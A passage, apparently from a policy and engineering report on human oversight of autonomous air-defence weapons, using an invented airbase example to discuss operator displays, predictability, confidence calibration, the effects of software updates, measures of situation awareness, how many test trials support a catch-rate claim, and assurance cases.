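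| Controls | One button, "STOP" | "Veto object 14" and "Pause all launches", each confirmed by the launchers |

The hostile label is the only false statement on the bad screen. The software is running normally, the mode is automatic and the camera fault is in the messages. But the sergeant would have only a minute to find the fault among forty messages, remember the radar-only labelling rule, walk to the other computer and work out the time to launch. A reviewer who checked each statement separately might well miss this problem and approve the screen.

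On the repaired screen, the blue line runs through object 14, and the overlap triggers an alarm. The sergeant vetoes the launch, sees the launchers confirm the veto, and then radios the helicopter. The other launches continue, so there is still a defence against any drone coming from the south.

The repaired version has more words, so the designer has to remove something. The forty messages can move to a page that opens on request, leaving only the unresolved faults on the map. During a mass attack, full text for every object would overwhelm the sergeant, so the screen should spell out only the next launch and any object whose sources disagree, and show the rest as plain symbols.

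## Help the overseer predict what the weapon will do

The countdown on the repaired screen covers the next minute, but the sergeant also needs some idea of how the airbase system will behave at four in the morning, in fog, with nine objects in the air. Some of that knowledge has to come from training, and the rest from warnings that the system has entered conditions where nobody knows how it will behave.

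### Predictable or understandable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can grasp why it behaves as it does.

An overseer may be able to predict what a weapon will do without understanding how it works, or understand how it works without being able to predict what it will do. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives the example of a combat dog, whose handler can usually foresee what it will do although nobody can look into its mind. A drone that maps tunnels by always following the widest passage is the opposite case. Anyone can understand the rule, but nobody can foresee the route without a map of the tunnels, which the drone is there to make.

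Holland Michel uses the example of a tunnel drone to show that even a highly reliable machine will do things its users could not have listed beforehand, because they don't know what it will encounter. Wood replies that this is also true of a soldier, and that the useful question is what the drone will do in a particular situation. An overseer can reasonably learn predictions such as "if the north camera is down and a helicopter approaches without a signal, the system will label it hostile".

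*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) states that neither property is fixed or measurable in the same way everywhere, because both depend on the user and the surroundings. A supplier who calls a weapon predictable should therefore say for whom and in what conditions.

### Why learned software is harder to foresee

The airbase system applies its fixed rule to low, slow objects that appear on radar without an identification signal. An engineer can read that rule and work out in advance what will happen to a medical helicopter. Suppose that the system's cameras feed software that learned to recognise drones from thousands of pictures. This software consists of millions of numbers that training adjusted until the labels came out right. No one can tell from reading those numbers how the software will label a helicopter in sleet, so someone has to test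 it.

Testers can't try every combination of conditions. If light, weather, distance, background and the number of objects each have four settings, there are 1,024 combinations, and a team that starts from a clear afternoon and varies one thing at a time will test 16 of them. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies and described AI as "brittle", meaning that it can struggle with tasks only slightly different from those it was trained for. The studies end in 2023, and image recognition has improved a good deal since, but those improvements don't fill the gaps in testing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still warns that military AI may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and that its performance can decline over time. UNIDIR has also pointed out that conflict makes realistic data hard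 to collect.

Enemies will look for the untested combinations. For example, an enemy could send a dozen cheap drones in different shapes and colours, note which ones the system ignores, and build the next hundred like those.

The software can also give a wrong label a high score. Recognition software typically divides 100% among the labels it was trained on. An object of a kind that was not in its training data, perhaps a paraglider, still gets one of those labels and may be labelled "drone, 96%".

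Two systems that are predictable separately may not be predictable together, and with ten systems there are 45 pairs to check. For example, a neighbouring base might fire an interceptor across the airbase's sector. The airbase system, following its rules, detects a fast object with no identification signal and fires at it. The neighbour's system, also following its rules, then fires at the airbase's interceptor. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions like this can create feedback loops, and that they may be more likely when the systems use machine learning.

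Holland Michel has called the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Spazian and colleagues describe the puzzle this creates about responsibility. It may be impossible to blame people for a particular failure they could not have anticipated, yet everyone knows that these systems fail somehow, which may be reason enough to anticipate harm. The practical answer for an overseer is to have a response ready for any surprise, such as pausing launches and calling the commander.

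### Stated limits and warnings

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series, concludes that an argument for trusting an autonomous system is useful only in the context it was made for. Whoever makes the argument should therefore state what it does and does not guarantee, and how much a change of context would affect the guarantee.

At the airbase, the stated limits might be visibility above 1 km, no more than 12 objects at once and every camera working. (All numbers in the airbase examples are invented.) But if the testers tried 12 objects only in clear weather and never more than three in fog, nine objects in fog would meet every limit despite never having been tested. The limit on objects should be "12 in clear weather, three in fog".

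Instruments can monitor limits like these and give early warning. If visibility is 4 km and falling by 1 km every ten minutes, the console can warn the sergeant half an hour before visibility reaches the limit, which leaves time to wake the commander.

Unfamiliar objects are harder to warn about. Software can compare each new picture with the ones it learned from and flag any that differ greatly. This might well catch the paraglider, but it would not catch the medical helicopter, which looks just like a drone on radar.

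Puscas describes proposals for systems that can display "I do not know" or prompt the operator for input. Someone has to decide in advance what the system does if the operator doesn't answer. For slow objects at the airbase, holding fire is probably the better default, though it could let a drone through.

### Confidence that means something

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the objects the system labels hostile with 90% confidence, about 90% should turn out to be hostile. Testers can check this by collecting the labels with that score and counting how many are correct.

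The average can hide a group for which the score is badly wrong:

| Sensors working | Labels with 90% confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Radar only | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All labels | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

When the camera has failed (second row), the label is little better than chance, even though the system looks perfectly calibrated in the last row. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for every condition the sergeant can recognise, and the console should use the figure for the condition that applies. Figures based on few labels will be rough, though. With 100 labels, the 54% could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

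Calibration also fails when the mix of objects changes. Suppose that in testing, 900 of every 1,000 low, slow, silent objects were drones and 100 were helicopters, so 90% was the right score. During a flood, rescue flights might raise the number of helicopters to 1,000 while drones stay at 900. Only 47% of the objects would then be drones, but the console would still show 90% because each object looks the same on radar as before.

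Even a well-calibrated score may be of little use. A system that gave every object in the original test a score of 90% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone pick out the helicopters. Puscas asks whether a display showing an 87% probability that a target is legitimate would help the operator, who would still not know whether 87% is enough or what the other 13% means. If the score is calibrated, a commander who lets the system fire at 100 such objects should expect about 13 mistakes, and whether the commander can accept that depends on what those 13 objects might be.

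### Previews and rehearsal

A preview shows what the system is set to do next. The countdown to the next launch is a simple one, but a preview can also show how the plan depends on events, such as "fires in 60 seconds if object 14 keeps its course; holds if it turns east". The sergeant could then ask the pilot by radio to turn east. A tunnel drone can't preview its route, but it can show what it will do at a fork or if it loses contact.

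Because a preview relies on the same software as the action, it can't reveal that object 14 is a helicopter.

Before the shift, the commander and sergeant could rehearse the night in simulation, using the real targeting software and that night's settings. They might fly a simulated helicopter in from the north with the camera working, then repeat the flight with the camera off. Changing one thing at a time shows them what the system's label for the helicopter depends on. If the system fires at the helicopter only in the second run, they learn that it needs the camera to avoid firing at a helicopter coming from the north.

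Rehearsal covers only what someone thought to simulate. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* observes that AI systems often behave predictably in simulation and then produce unexpected results in the field, where they meet deception and changing conditions. The crew should treat a successful rehearsal as evidence only about the flights they simulated.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

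An explanation could make people better at judging a machine or simply more willing to agree with it. An experimenter can distinguish these effects only by including cases in which the machine is wrong. Mercado and colleagues' experiment included such cases, and fuller explanations led people to reject more of the wrong plans and accept more of the right ones. If the explanations had only increased trust, people would have accepted more of the wrong plans too.

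Those explanations were accurate, which isn't guaranteed with learned software. Wood cites computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of software that analysed a picture of a dog. One heat map highlighted the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky". A second map, for "transverse flute", looked almost the same. An operator who saw only the map for the software's chosen label might find it persuasive even if the label was absurd.

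Puscas lists other ways explanations can fail. They can reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, overwhelm people with detail, or lead them to skip a check they should have made. They also take time to read during combat. Even a fully transparent system could cause problems, because investigators might then blame the operator alone for a mistake.

A plain reason such as "radar only" at least gives the sergeant something to check. A heat map of a blurred shape doesn't.

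### Training a mental model

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. Operators form one with or without training, and they tend to carry over habits from an old console to a new one. Puscas argues that training should cover how much the system does by itself, how its behaviour changes between environments, and where it is weakest. One expert Puscas interviewed said engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses.

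Puscas also quotes Hawley, the Army psychologist who worked on Patriot, as saying that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Early research on self-driving cars suggests a particular danger when the machine does most but not all of the work. Drivers crashed when they thought the car was more automated than it was at that moment. The airbase has the same problem if the sergeant has put one sector on approval and left the others on automatic.

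Overseers need to practice with simulated failures because real ones are rare. If the system gives five wrong labels a year, most sergeants will see no more than one or two, but a simulator can show them 50 in a day. A good exercise would pause before each launch so the trainee can predict what the system will do and why, then show the result. It should include pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as the same helicopter with its transponder on and off. Trainees should also be told the true failure rate, or a day of constant mistakes may teach them to veto everything.

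People learn slowly from such evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users adjust their estimate of an AI's accuracy too little after both its successes and its failures. The paper suggests displaying the AI's past performance and the number of examples behind it. For the sergeant, "radar-only labels: 54 of 100 correct" would be more useful than a memory of the last two labels.

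The pattern of a weapon's errors matters as well as their number. In experiments with a simple labelling game, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019) found that people learned an AI's weak spots more easily when few features defined them and the AI failed there every time. A weapon that always mislabels silent helicopters may therefore be easier to supervise than one that makes fewer but random mistakes.

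Wood would go further and give each system, or small group of systems, a dedicated handler who trains with it as a dog handler does. Familiarity can teach a handler things that are hard to put into words. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, for example, but thinks describing them to a stranger would achieve little. The proposal would take a lot of training for a console that someone must watch all night, every night, because each relief operator would need the same familiarity. A software update can also change a system's behaviour overnight without changing its appearance, a problem that dog handlers do not face.

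### When a better update makes the team worse

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of such an update. Online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time and always wrong about one recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares, so workers could learn when to trust it.

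Halfway through, some players received a version that was right 85% of the time. Their scores rose if the new version made only familiar kinds of errors. If it made mistakes on objects that the old version had got right, they did worse than players who received no update, because they had to relearn where it failed.

The payments show how this can happen. A player who knows the old pattern accepts 80 of every 100 answers and earns 320 cents. Suppose the update fixes all the old errors but makes 15 new ones among the answers that the player trusts. Out of habit, the player accepts the same 80 answers, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong. The player earns 260 cents and loses 240, leaving 20. This is the worst case for a player who never adapts, and the real players did recover. But they got a result immediately after every object, while a sergeant may wait months to learn that a label was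 wrong.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained the old versions of their programs on 200 examples and the new versions on 5,000. In predicting hospital deaths, one new version was better overall but got wrong 60% of the cases that the old version had got right. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy suffered.

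Later work has found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that the rate of new errors exceeded 60% in some updates, although in tasks such as summarising, even a slight drop in quality could count as an error. Updates that improved performance only a little tended to introduce more new errors. The paper proposes a training method that reduces these errors.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines ways to predict such losses by comparing older and newer versions of small, openly available models. On one set of programming problems, the older version in each pair solved between 121 and 296, and the newer version failed 17 to 40 of those. The newer model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure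 of how far the two versions differed helped more often. No single signal was best for every task or every update. The study did not test target-recognition systems, and much larger models may lose fewer answers, but the result is a reason to be wary of any supplier who promises that a confidence score will reveal the errors an update introduces.

Users are unlikely to notice for themselves how an update has changed a system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the danger is greatest for people who know the old version well and trust it, and that they recover more slowly if they can't tell how its reasoning has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The agent changed in response over five rounds, sometimes for the worse. Although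 warned that this could happen, participants still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. Those who watched the old and new versions side by side, on the board where the two versions' scores differed most, were significantly better at telling whether the change was an improvement. Demonstrations on a randomly chosen board, or on the board where people had given their feedback, worked less well.

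A weapon's developer could copy that method by running the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and showing the sergeant the cases where they disagreed, starting with objects that only the old version had labelled correctly. The sergeant should also see the totals, because one dramatic case can mislead. The console's performance record should restart from zero, since the existing record describes the old version. Until the sergeant has retrained, the system could require approval whenever the two versions disagree. Reviewers should decide separately whether the update enters service at all.

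### Is it enough to know the limits?

Wood argues that people who use a weapon need to know when it works and when it doesn't, and that knowing why is mainly useful to designers and troubleshooters. Explanations take time that soldiers may not have. They may also lead an army to cut training, on the assumption that anyone can operate a system that explains itself. If a weapon is out of contact, nobody can read its explanations.

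Other work starts instead from whether people can explain a system's decisions. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) take the position stated in their title, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. Geopolitical Hub argues that a commander can't exercise the reasonable judgment that the law requires if nobody can reconstruct why a system chose its target. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense, if nobody can explain its outcome.

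The legal objection seems too broad. A commander who knows from thorough tests how often a weapon misidentifies what it detects in similar conditions has some basis for judging whether to use it, even without understanding its software. A plausible explanation of the weapon's behavior would be a poor substitute for those tests.

Wood's argument is weaker where the limits are incomplete. He cites the Vincennes as a failure of teamwork that explainable software would not have prevented. But the operator who reported an F-14 apparently did not realise that his identification equipment was still querying the area around the airport. Knowing this detail of its inner workings would have given him a reason to query the aircraft again.

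Knowing a little about how the system works also helps people foresee failures that nobody has listed. Suppose a sergeant has memorised the warning that the system may fire at medical helicopters when the north camera is down. If the sergeant also knows that the radar rule treats aircraft as hostile when they send no transponder signal, they can work out that a light aircraft with a dead transponder is in danger too.

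Knowing the weapon's limits is enough if the overseer can see whether it is within them, tests have shown that it rarely makes a serious mistake there, and it is safe to stop or restrict the weapon as soon as it leaves them. A weapon that targets warships for ten minutes in an empty stretch of ocean may come close to meeting these conditions. At the airbase, sensors fail during the shift and pausing the defence can lead to deaths, so the sergeant also needs to know which sensors each label depends on and what the system does without them. The sergeant can leave the millions of numbers inside the camera software to the engineers.

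## Test whether overseers have the awareness claimed

A sergeant who learned the radar-only labelling rule in a classroom may not think of it when a helicopter appears at three in the morning, after five hours of empty sky. To find out, testers have to present trained operators with something they should notice, then record what the operators do. The American directive leaves testers to decide what to measure and how many trials to run.

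### Ways to measure awareness

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 earlier reviews, identifies 38 measurement tools. The one with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. It works like this:

1. Testers turn the list of information the overseer needs into questions at all three of Endsley's levels.
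2. They run a realistic exercise, freeze it at a moment the operator can't predict, and blank the screens.
3. The operator answers several of the questions from memory.
4. The exercise resumes, and the testers later compare the answers with what was really happening.

At the airbase, the questions might be "Which sensors are offline?", "What evidence supports the hostile label on object 14?" and "What will the system do in the next minute if you do nothing?" Testers should score the levels separately, because a single total would not show which level an overseer had missed. A sergeant who answers only the first question correctly has seen the failed camera without realising what it means.

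In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the exercise keeps running and the screens stay on. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the tester times the answer. An operator who knows the answer, or knows where to look, will reply quickly. Testers can disguise the question as a call from headquarters asking which launchers are ready. But a question can give the answer away, because a sergeant who hears "Is the north camera working?" will go and check.

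The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators fill in afterwards. They rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The usual score is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose one sergeant's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply, which gives a score of 21. Another sergeant with the same supply understood much less (9) but had an easier night (6 for demand), and also scores 21.

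The most direct measure of awareness is how operators respond to seeded faults, which are errors that testers deliberately place in an exercise. For example, testers might disable the north camera, send in a simulated helicopter, and record whether the sergeant vetoes the launch in time. A veto after launch counts as a miss. The exercise also needs real drones approaching from the north with the camera off, because otherwise a sergeant who vetoed everything would get a perfect score.

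Seeded faults show whether operators stop the weapon, but not why an operator failed to. SAGAT and eye tracking can help explain a failure, though eye tracking mainly shows what a person looked at rather than what they understood.

### How good the measures are

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley's review of earlier studies, compared SAGAT and SPAM. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 that checked SAGAT found either effect.

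The comparison favours SAGAT, but it comes from SAGAT's inventor, and it assumes that the expected differences were real. If two displays were equally good, a study that correctly found no difference would count against the measure it used. Other reviewers consider SAGAT intrusive, and one construction study found SPAM less intrusive. SAGAT also requires freezing the task, which is impractical in very short trials and in real operations.

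Endsley also reported that both measures predicted how well people performed, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The comparison appeared online before its 2021 print publication, and Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues challenged these averages in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020). Endsley had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so, which left out about half of them. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 results from 38 of the papers, the average correlation across measures fell to 0.29, which the filtered average had overstated by 56%.

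*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate association between awareness and performance. The correlation was 0.29, so differences in measured awareness account for only about 8% of the variation in performance. Awareness still matters, but a sergeant who understands the danger can press the button too late. A reviewer therefore can't accept a good SAGAT score as proof that operators will stop wrong launches.

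Self-ratings are much weaker evidence. Endsley's separate 2020 review found that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM reported no significant correlation, though a few found moderate ones. Self-ratings seem to reflect people's confidence and workload more than what they know. In one study that tested both knowledge and confidence, people with higher SART scores were more confident but gave less accurate answers. Ratings can also depend on the outcome, because people who have just succeeded tend to assume they understood the situation.

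The vest experiment by Wang and colleagues used SART, so its scores have these weaknesses. Their paper cites evidence against adding SART's three parts together. When licensed control-room operators filled in the questionnaire, their ratings of demand and supply behaved like ratings of workload, but their ratings of understanding did not.

Self-ratings are still useful for finding overconfidence. If a sergeant is certain that every camera is working when one has failed, the trainers need to know about the certainty as well as the mistake.

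### How many trials are enough

Suppose the developer claims that overseers catch at least 95% of wrong launches. If their true rate is exactly 95%, the chance that they catch two in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that they catch 59 in a row is:

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, or just under 5%

A crew with a catch rate of 95% or lower would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing 59 independent trials without a miss. This is what showing a 95% catch rate "with 95% confidence" means. Fifty-eight trials are not enough, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%. To show a 99% catch rate with the same confidence, the crew would need 299 trials without a miss.

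Requiring a perfect record shortens the test, but good crews can fail it. The last column of this table gives the chance that a crew that really catches 99% of wrong launches would pass.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed to show 95% | Chance that a 99% crew passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 59 trials, extend the test to 93 after a miss, and extend it to 124 after a second miss, the crew gets three chances to pass. A crew with a true rate of 95% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of less than 5%.

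### Why repeated trials count for less

These figures assume that each trial is independent, as if a different operator took part every time, but testers usually run many trials on a few people. A sergeant who never understood the labelling rule may miss the same fault 12 times, and the last 11 misses add little information. The same is true of 12 successes by an unusually sharp sergeant.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

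design effect = 1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how alike one person's results are. With ten operators, 12 trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The 120 trials therefore provide only as much information as 120 ÷ 3.2, or about 38, independent trials. That is too few to support the 95% claim even if nobody misses a fault.

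More trials on the same ten people can't solve the problem. However many they complete, the total never carries the weight of more than 50 independent trials (10 ÷ 0.2). Testing more people is far more efficient:

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 120 | 38 |
| 16 | 12 | 192 | 60 |
| 24 | 4 | 96 | 60 |

The conversion is approximate, especially when misses are rare. Testers also can't measure the correlation from a test with no misses, so they have to estimate it beforehand from similar tests.

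Test faults can also be too similar. Testing operators on fifty-nine failures of the north camera would show how well they handle that failure, but not whether they would notice that the system had frozen.

### When wrong engagements are rare

Suppose that one engagement in 200 is wrong, and that the overseer stops 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Over 20,000 engagements, the results would be:

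| | Wrong engagements | Right engagements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun by the system | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |
| Stopped by the overseer | 90 | 995 | 1,085 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 stops, about 8%, are correct. As with false alarms, the mistaken stops outnumber the correct ones because so many of the engagements are right.

Each mistaken stop may let a drone through, which can lead the commander to question the sergeant's interventions and the sergeant to doubt their own judgment. The easiest way to avoid criticism is to stop fewer launches. At first this seems harmless, because a sergeant who watches 100 engagements and stops none of them has a 61% chance of never seeing a wrong one. The sergeant comes to trust the system more and check it less, despite having learned almost nothing about how it handles helicopters.

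Measuring overall accuracy would make this worse. An overseer who never stops anything makes the right choice in 99.5% of engagements, while the attentive overseer in the table does so in only 95%. Ranking them by accuracy would therefore favor the one who need not be paying attention. Testers should instead separately report the share of wrong engagements stopped and the share of right ones stopped.

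If a reliable flight list cut the share of correct engagements that operators mistakenly stop from 5% to 0.5%, nearly half of all stops would be correct. It also helps to explain to operators at the start that most of their stops will be wrong, and to tell them afterwards which ones were right.

The rarity of wrong engagements also makes testing difficult. If one engagement in 200 were wrong, testers would need about 11,800 engagements to produce 59 wrong ones. They therefore have to make faults more common than in real life, which makes operators more alert. A realistic test can reduce this effect but not remove it, so the measured catch rate will probably be somewhat too high.

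### A test for the airbase

The developer of the invented airbase system might claim that trained sergeants stop the system in time in at least 95% of cases where it is about to fire at a slow friendly aircraft. The claim doesn't cover fast jets because the sergeant usually has too little time to save one. All the numbers in this test are invented.

The testers pick 24 sergeants at random from the units that will use the system, all of whom have finished the ordinary training course. Each works six full night shifts on the real console, which is connected to a simulator instead of the launchers. The sergeants know that the exercise may include faults but not how many or when. Each sergeant gets four faults at random times across the six shifts, so some shifts have none and others have more than one.

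| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Boredom | After at least five quiet hours, the north camera fails without an alarm, and a silent helicopter arrives. |
| Fog | The system labels a rescue helicopter hostile while two drones approach from other directions. |
| Degraded link | The picture arrives several seconds late, and the launchers don't confirm the first veto. |
| Active opponent | An opposing team sends a drone along the medical route just before a real medical flight. |

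Testers can choose such faults using system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding ways a command could cause harm. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes four: a command can be missing, unwanted, badly timed, or too long or short. For the sergeant, these could be failing to veto a shot at a helicopter, vetoing a shot at a drone, vetoing after launch, and leaving the defence paused after the helicopter has landed. In a case the guidebook cites, an aircraft flown by a neural network had already been through the required safety processes when a team applied the method and found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software.

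The test produces 96 faults, which are equivalent to 60 independent trials if the correlation is 0.2. To pass, the sergeants must therefore miss none of the faults, and they may veto no more than 1% of the launches at real drones. If the developer thinks allowing no misses is too strict, the test could instead use 38 sergeants with four faults each and allow one miss in total. The testers, the developer and the reviewer should agree on these terms in writing before the first shift.

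A pass would support the claim only for this mixture of conditions. Each sergeant is tested once in each condition, so there are 24 independent trials in fog. With no misses, those trials alone show a catch rate of at least 88% in fog. If the base often has fog, the reviewer may want 59 sergeants tested in it.

The opposing team should also have some nights when it can try anything, such as jamming the link whenever the sergeant picks up the phone. Those nights can reveal new ways for oversight to fail, but they can't provide an average catch rate because the team will target weak points.

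Testers should run SAGAT in separate sessions, because repeated freezes would keep the sergeants awake and hint at what the testers cared about. They should freeze the exercise during both busy and quiet periods. In an experiment with unmanned inspection vehicles, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024, *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*).

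This programme would take 144 night shifts, or 24 nights with six consoles running at once. A smaller test would support only a weaker claim. If twenty sergeants each faced one fault and all of them caught it, the test would show a detection rate of at least 86%.

### Ways a test can flatter the system

Some of these are dishonest, but most can happen when a well-meaning team is short of time:

- The operators are volunteers, the best crews or people who helped to build the system.
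- Sessions last an hour and take place during the day.
- Operators practise the same faults the day before, or can guess from an instructor's behaviour that one is coming.
- Every seeded fault sets off an alarm, so the test never covers faults that the system fails to detect.
- The flight list and other independent sources are always complete and correct.
- Testers count a late stop as a catch, or leave out trials in which the operator never responded.
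- After seeing the results, the team discards a missed fault because of a "simulator problem" but keeps the successes that had the same problem.
- The report combines easy and hard conditions, or gives the number of trials without the number of people.
- Operators rate their own awareness after learning how well they did.

To catch most of these, a reviewer needs the original test plan and the record of every trial, including the discarded ones.

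### American test guidance

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024) covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which examine whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. These requirements are close to what the airbase test measures. But like the directive, the manual sets no pass mark, so two test teams could reach different conclusions about the same console.

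The manual also requires test data that the developers never see, which makes it harder to tune the software to the test. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because suitable test procedures were not yet mature. Those fields have advanced quickly since December 2024, so this exclusion matters more now.

The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives more practical advice, but it is not mandatory. It recommends measuring perception, understanding and projection, and allowing for stress, workload and fatigue. For systems with a person on the loop, it says testers should assess whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. That advice is sound, but a tester who followed only that part could miss the most dangerous case, in which the system is wrong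 and raises no alert. The guidebook acknowledges that the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

The Department of Defense released an earlier guide, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), that February. In a June webinar, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited contributions to a second version. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists the February guidebook and the broader test instruction behind the manual, but no replacement for either. The rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons could change all these documents, so testers should check for newer versions.

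### A smaller test office

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in combat conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office oversees the more important programmes and approves their test plans.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He argued in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that some of its functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth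 directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some of them also lacked the expertise to oversee the programmes they inherited.

In August 2026, members of Congress who opposed the cuts wrote to Hegseth, quoting further findings from the audit (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, for which GAO gives several reasons. Staff also lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route, and the auditors were concerned that the services might be using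 such routes to avoid operational testing. The members also wrote that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

None of this shows that a particular autonomous weapon has gone untested, and some of the old office's work may well have been unnecessary. But tests of overseers are slow, expensive and easy to weaken unnoticed, so they depend more than most tests on a sceptical outsider with time to read the test plan. If the airbase system were American, it would probably already be exempt from senior review. If it were also missing from the oversight list, the test office would not have to approve the plan either, and the service that wanted the system could decide how many sergeants to test when they are tired.

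## Present the case to a reviewer and keep it valid in service

If all 24 sergeants pass the night-shift test, the airbase developer has one strong piece of evidence. The reviewer must still judge what it proves, whether the developer left anything out, and how long the result will stay true. An assurance case sets out the reasoning so that a skeptic can find any weak step.

### The parts of an assurance case

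Suppose the developer wants to show that sergeants will notice a failed camera. The case would need five things:

- **A claim**, which is a statement that could turn out to be false: "Sergeants notice a failed north camera within a minute."
- **Evidence**, such as records or measurements: the logs of 24 test shifts on which the camera failed.
- **An argument**, which explains why the evidence supports the claim: the testers chose the sergeants at random and didn't tell them when the camera would fail, so other sergeants should do about as well.
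- **Context**, meaning the conditions the claim covers: trained sergeants, each watching one console.
- **Doubts** that could defeat the claim: sergeants who know they are in a test may be more alert than usual.

A developer could easily leave out the argument, delivering thousands of pages of logs without explaining why results from a simulator should hold on the real system. Doubts can come from direct evidence against the claim, such as a recorded miss, or from a flaw in its support, such as an unrealistic simulator, which removes a reason to believe the claim without showing that it is false.

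Industries such as nuclear power, rail and aerospace have long used safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. "Safe" is an awkward word for a weapon, which is supposed to cause harm, so the top claim should name the harm that the overseer has to prevent, which is an unintended engagement.

### Drawing the argument

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, puts each claim, called a "goal", in a rectangle. A parallelogram contains the explanation of how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, a circle contains evidence and a rounded box contains context. Arrows lead from the top claim down to the evidence, and a small diamond marks a claim that has no support yet.

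The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) describes two additions that help a reviewer. Confidence arguments give the reasons for trusting a particular step, such as the reasons to believe that a test log is complete. A "dialectic" extension lets people add objections to the diagram, where they stay visible until someone answers them.

A diagram isn't essential. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simpler version of the same technique, and a table is enough for a small case.

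### AMLAS and SACE

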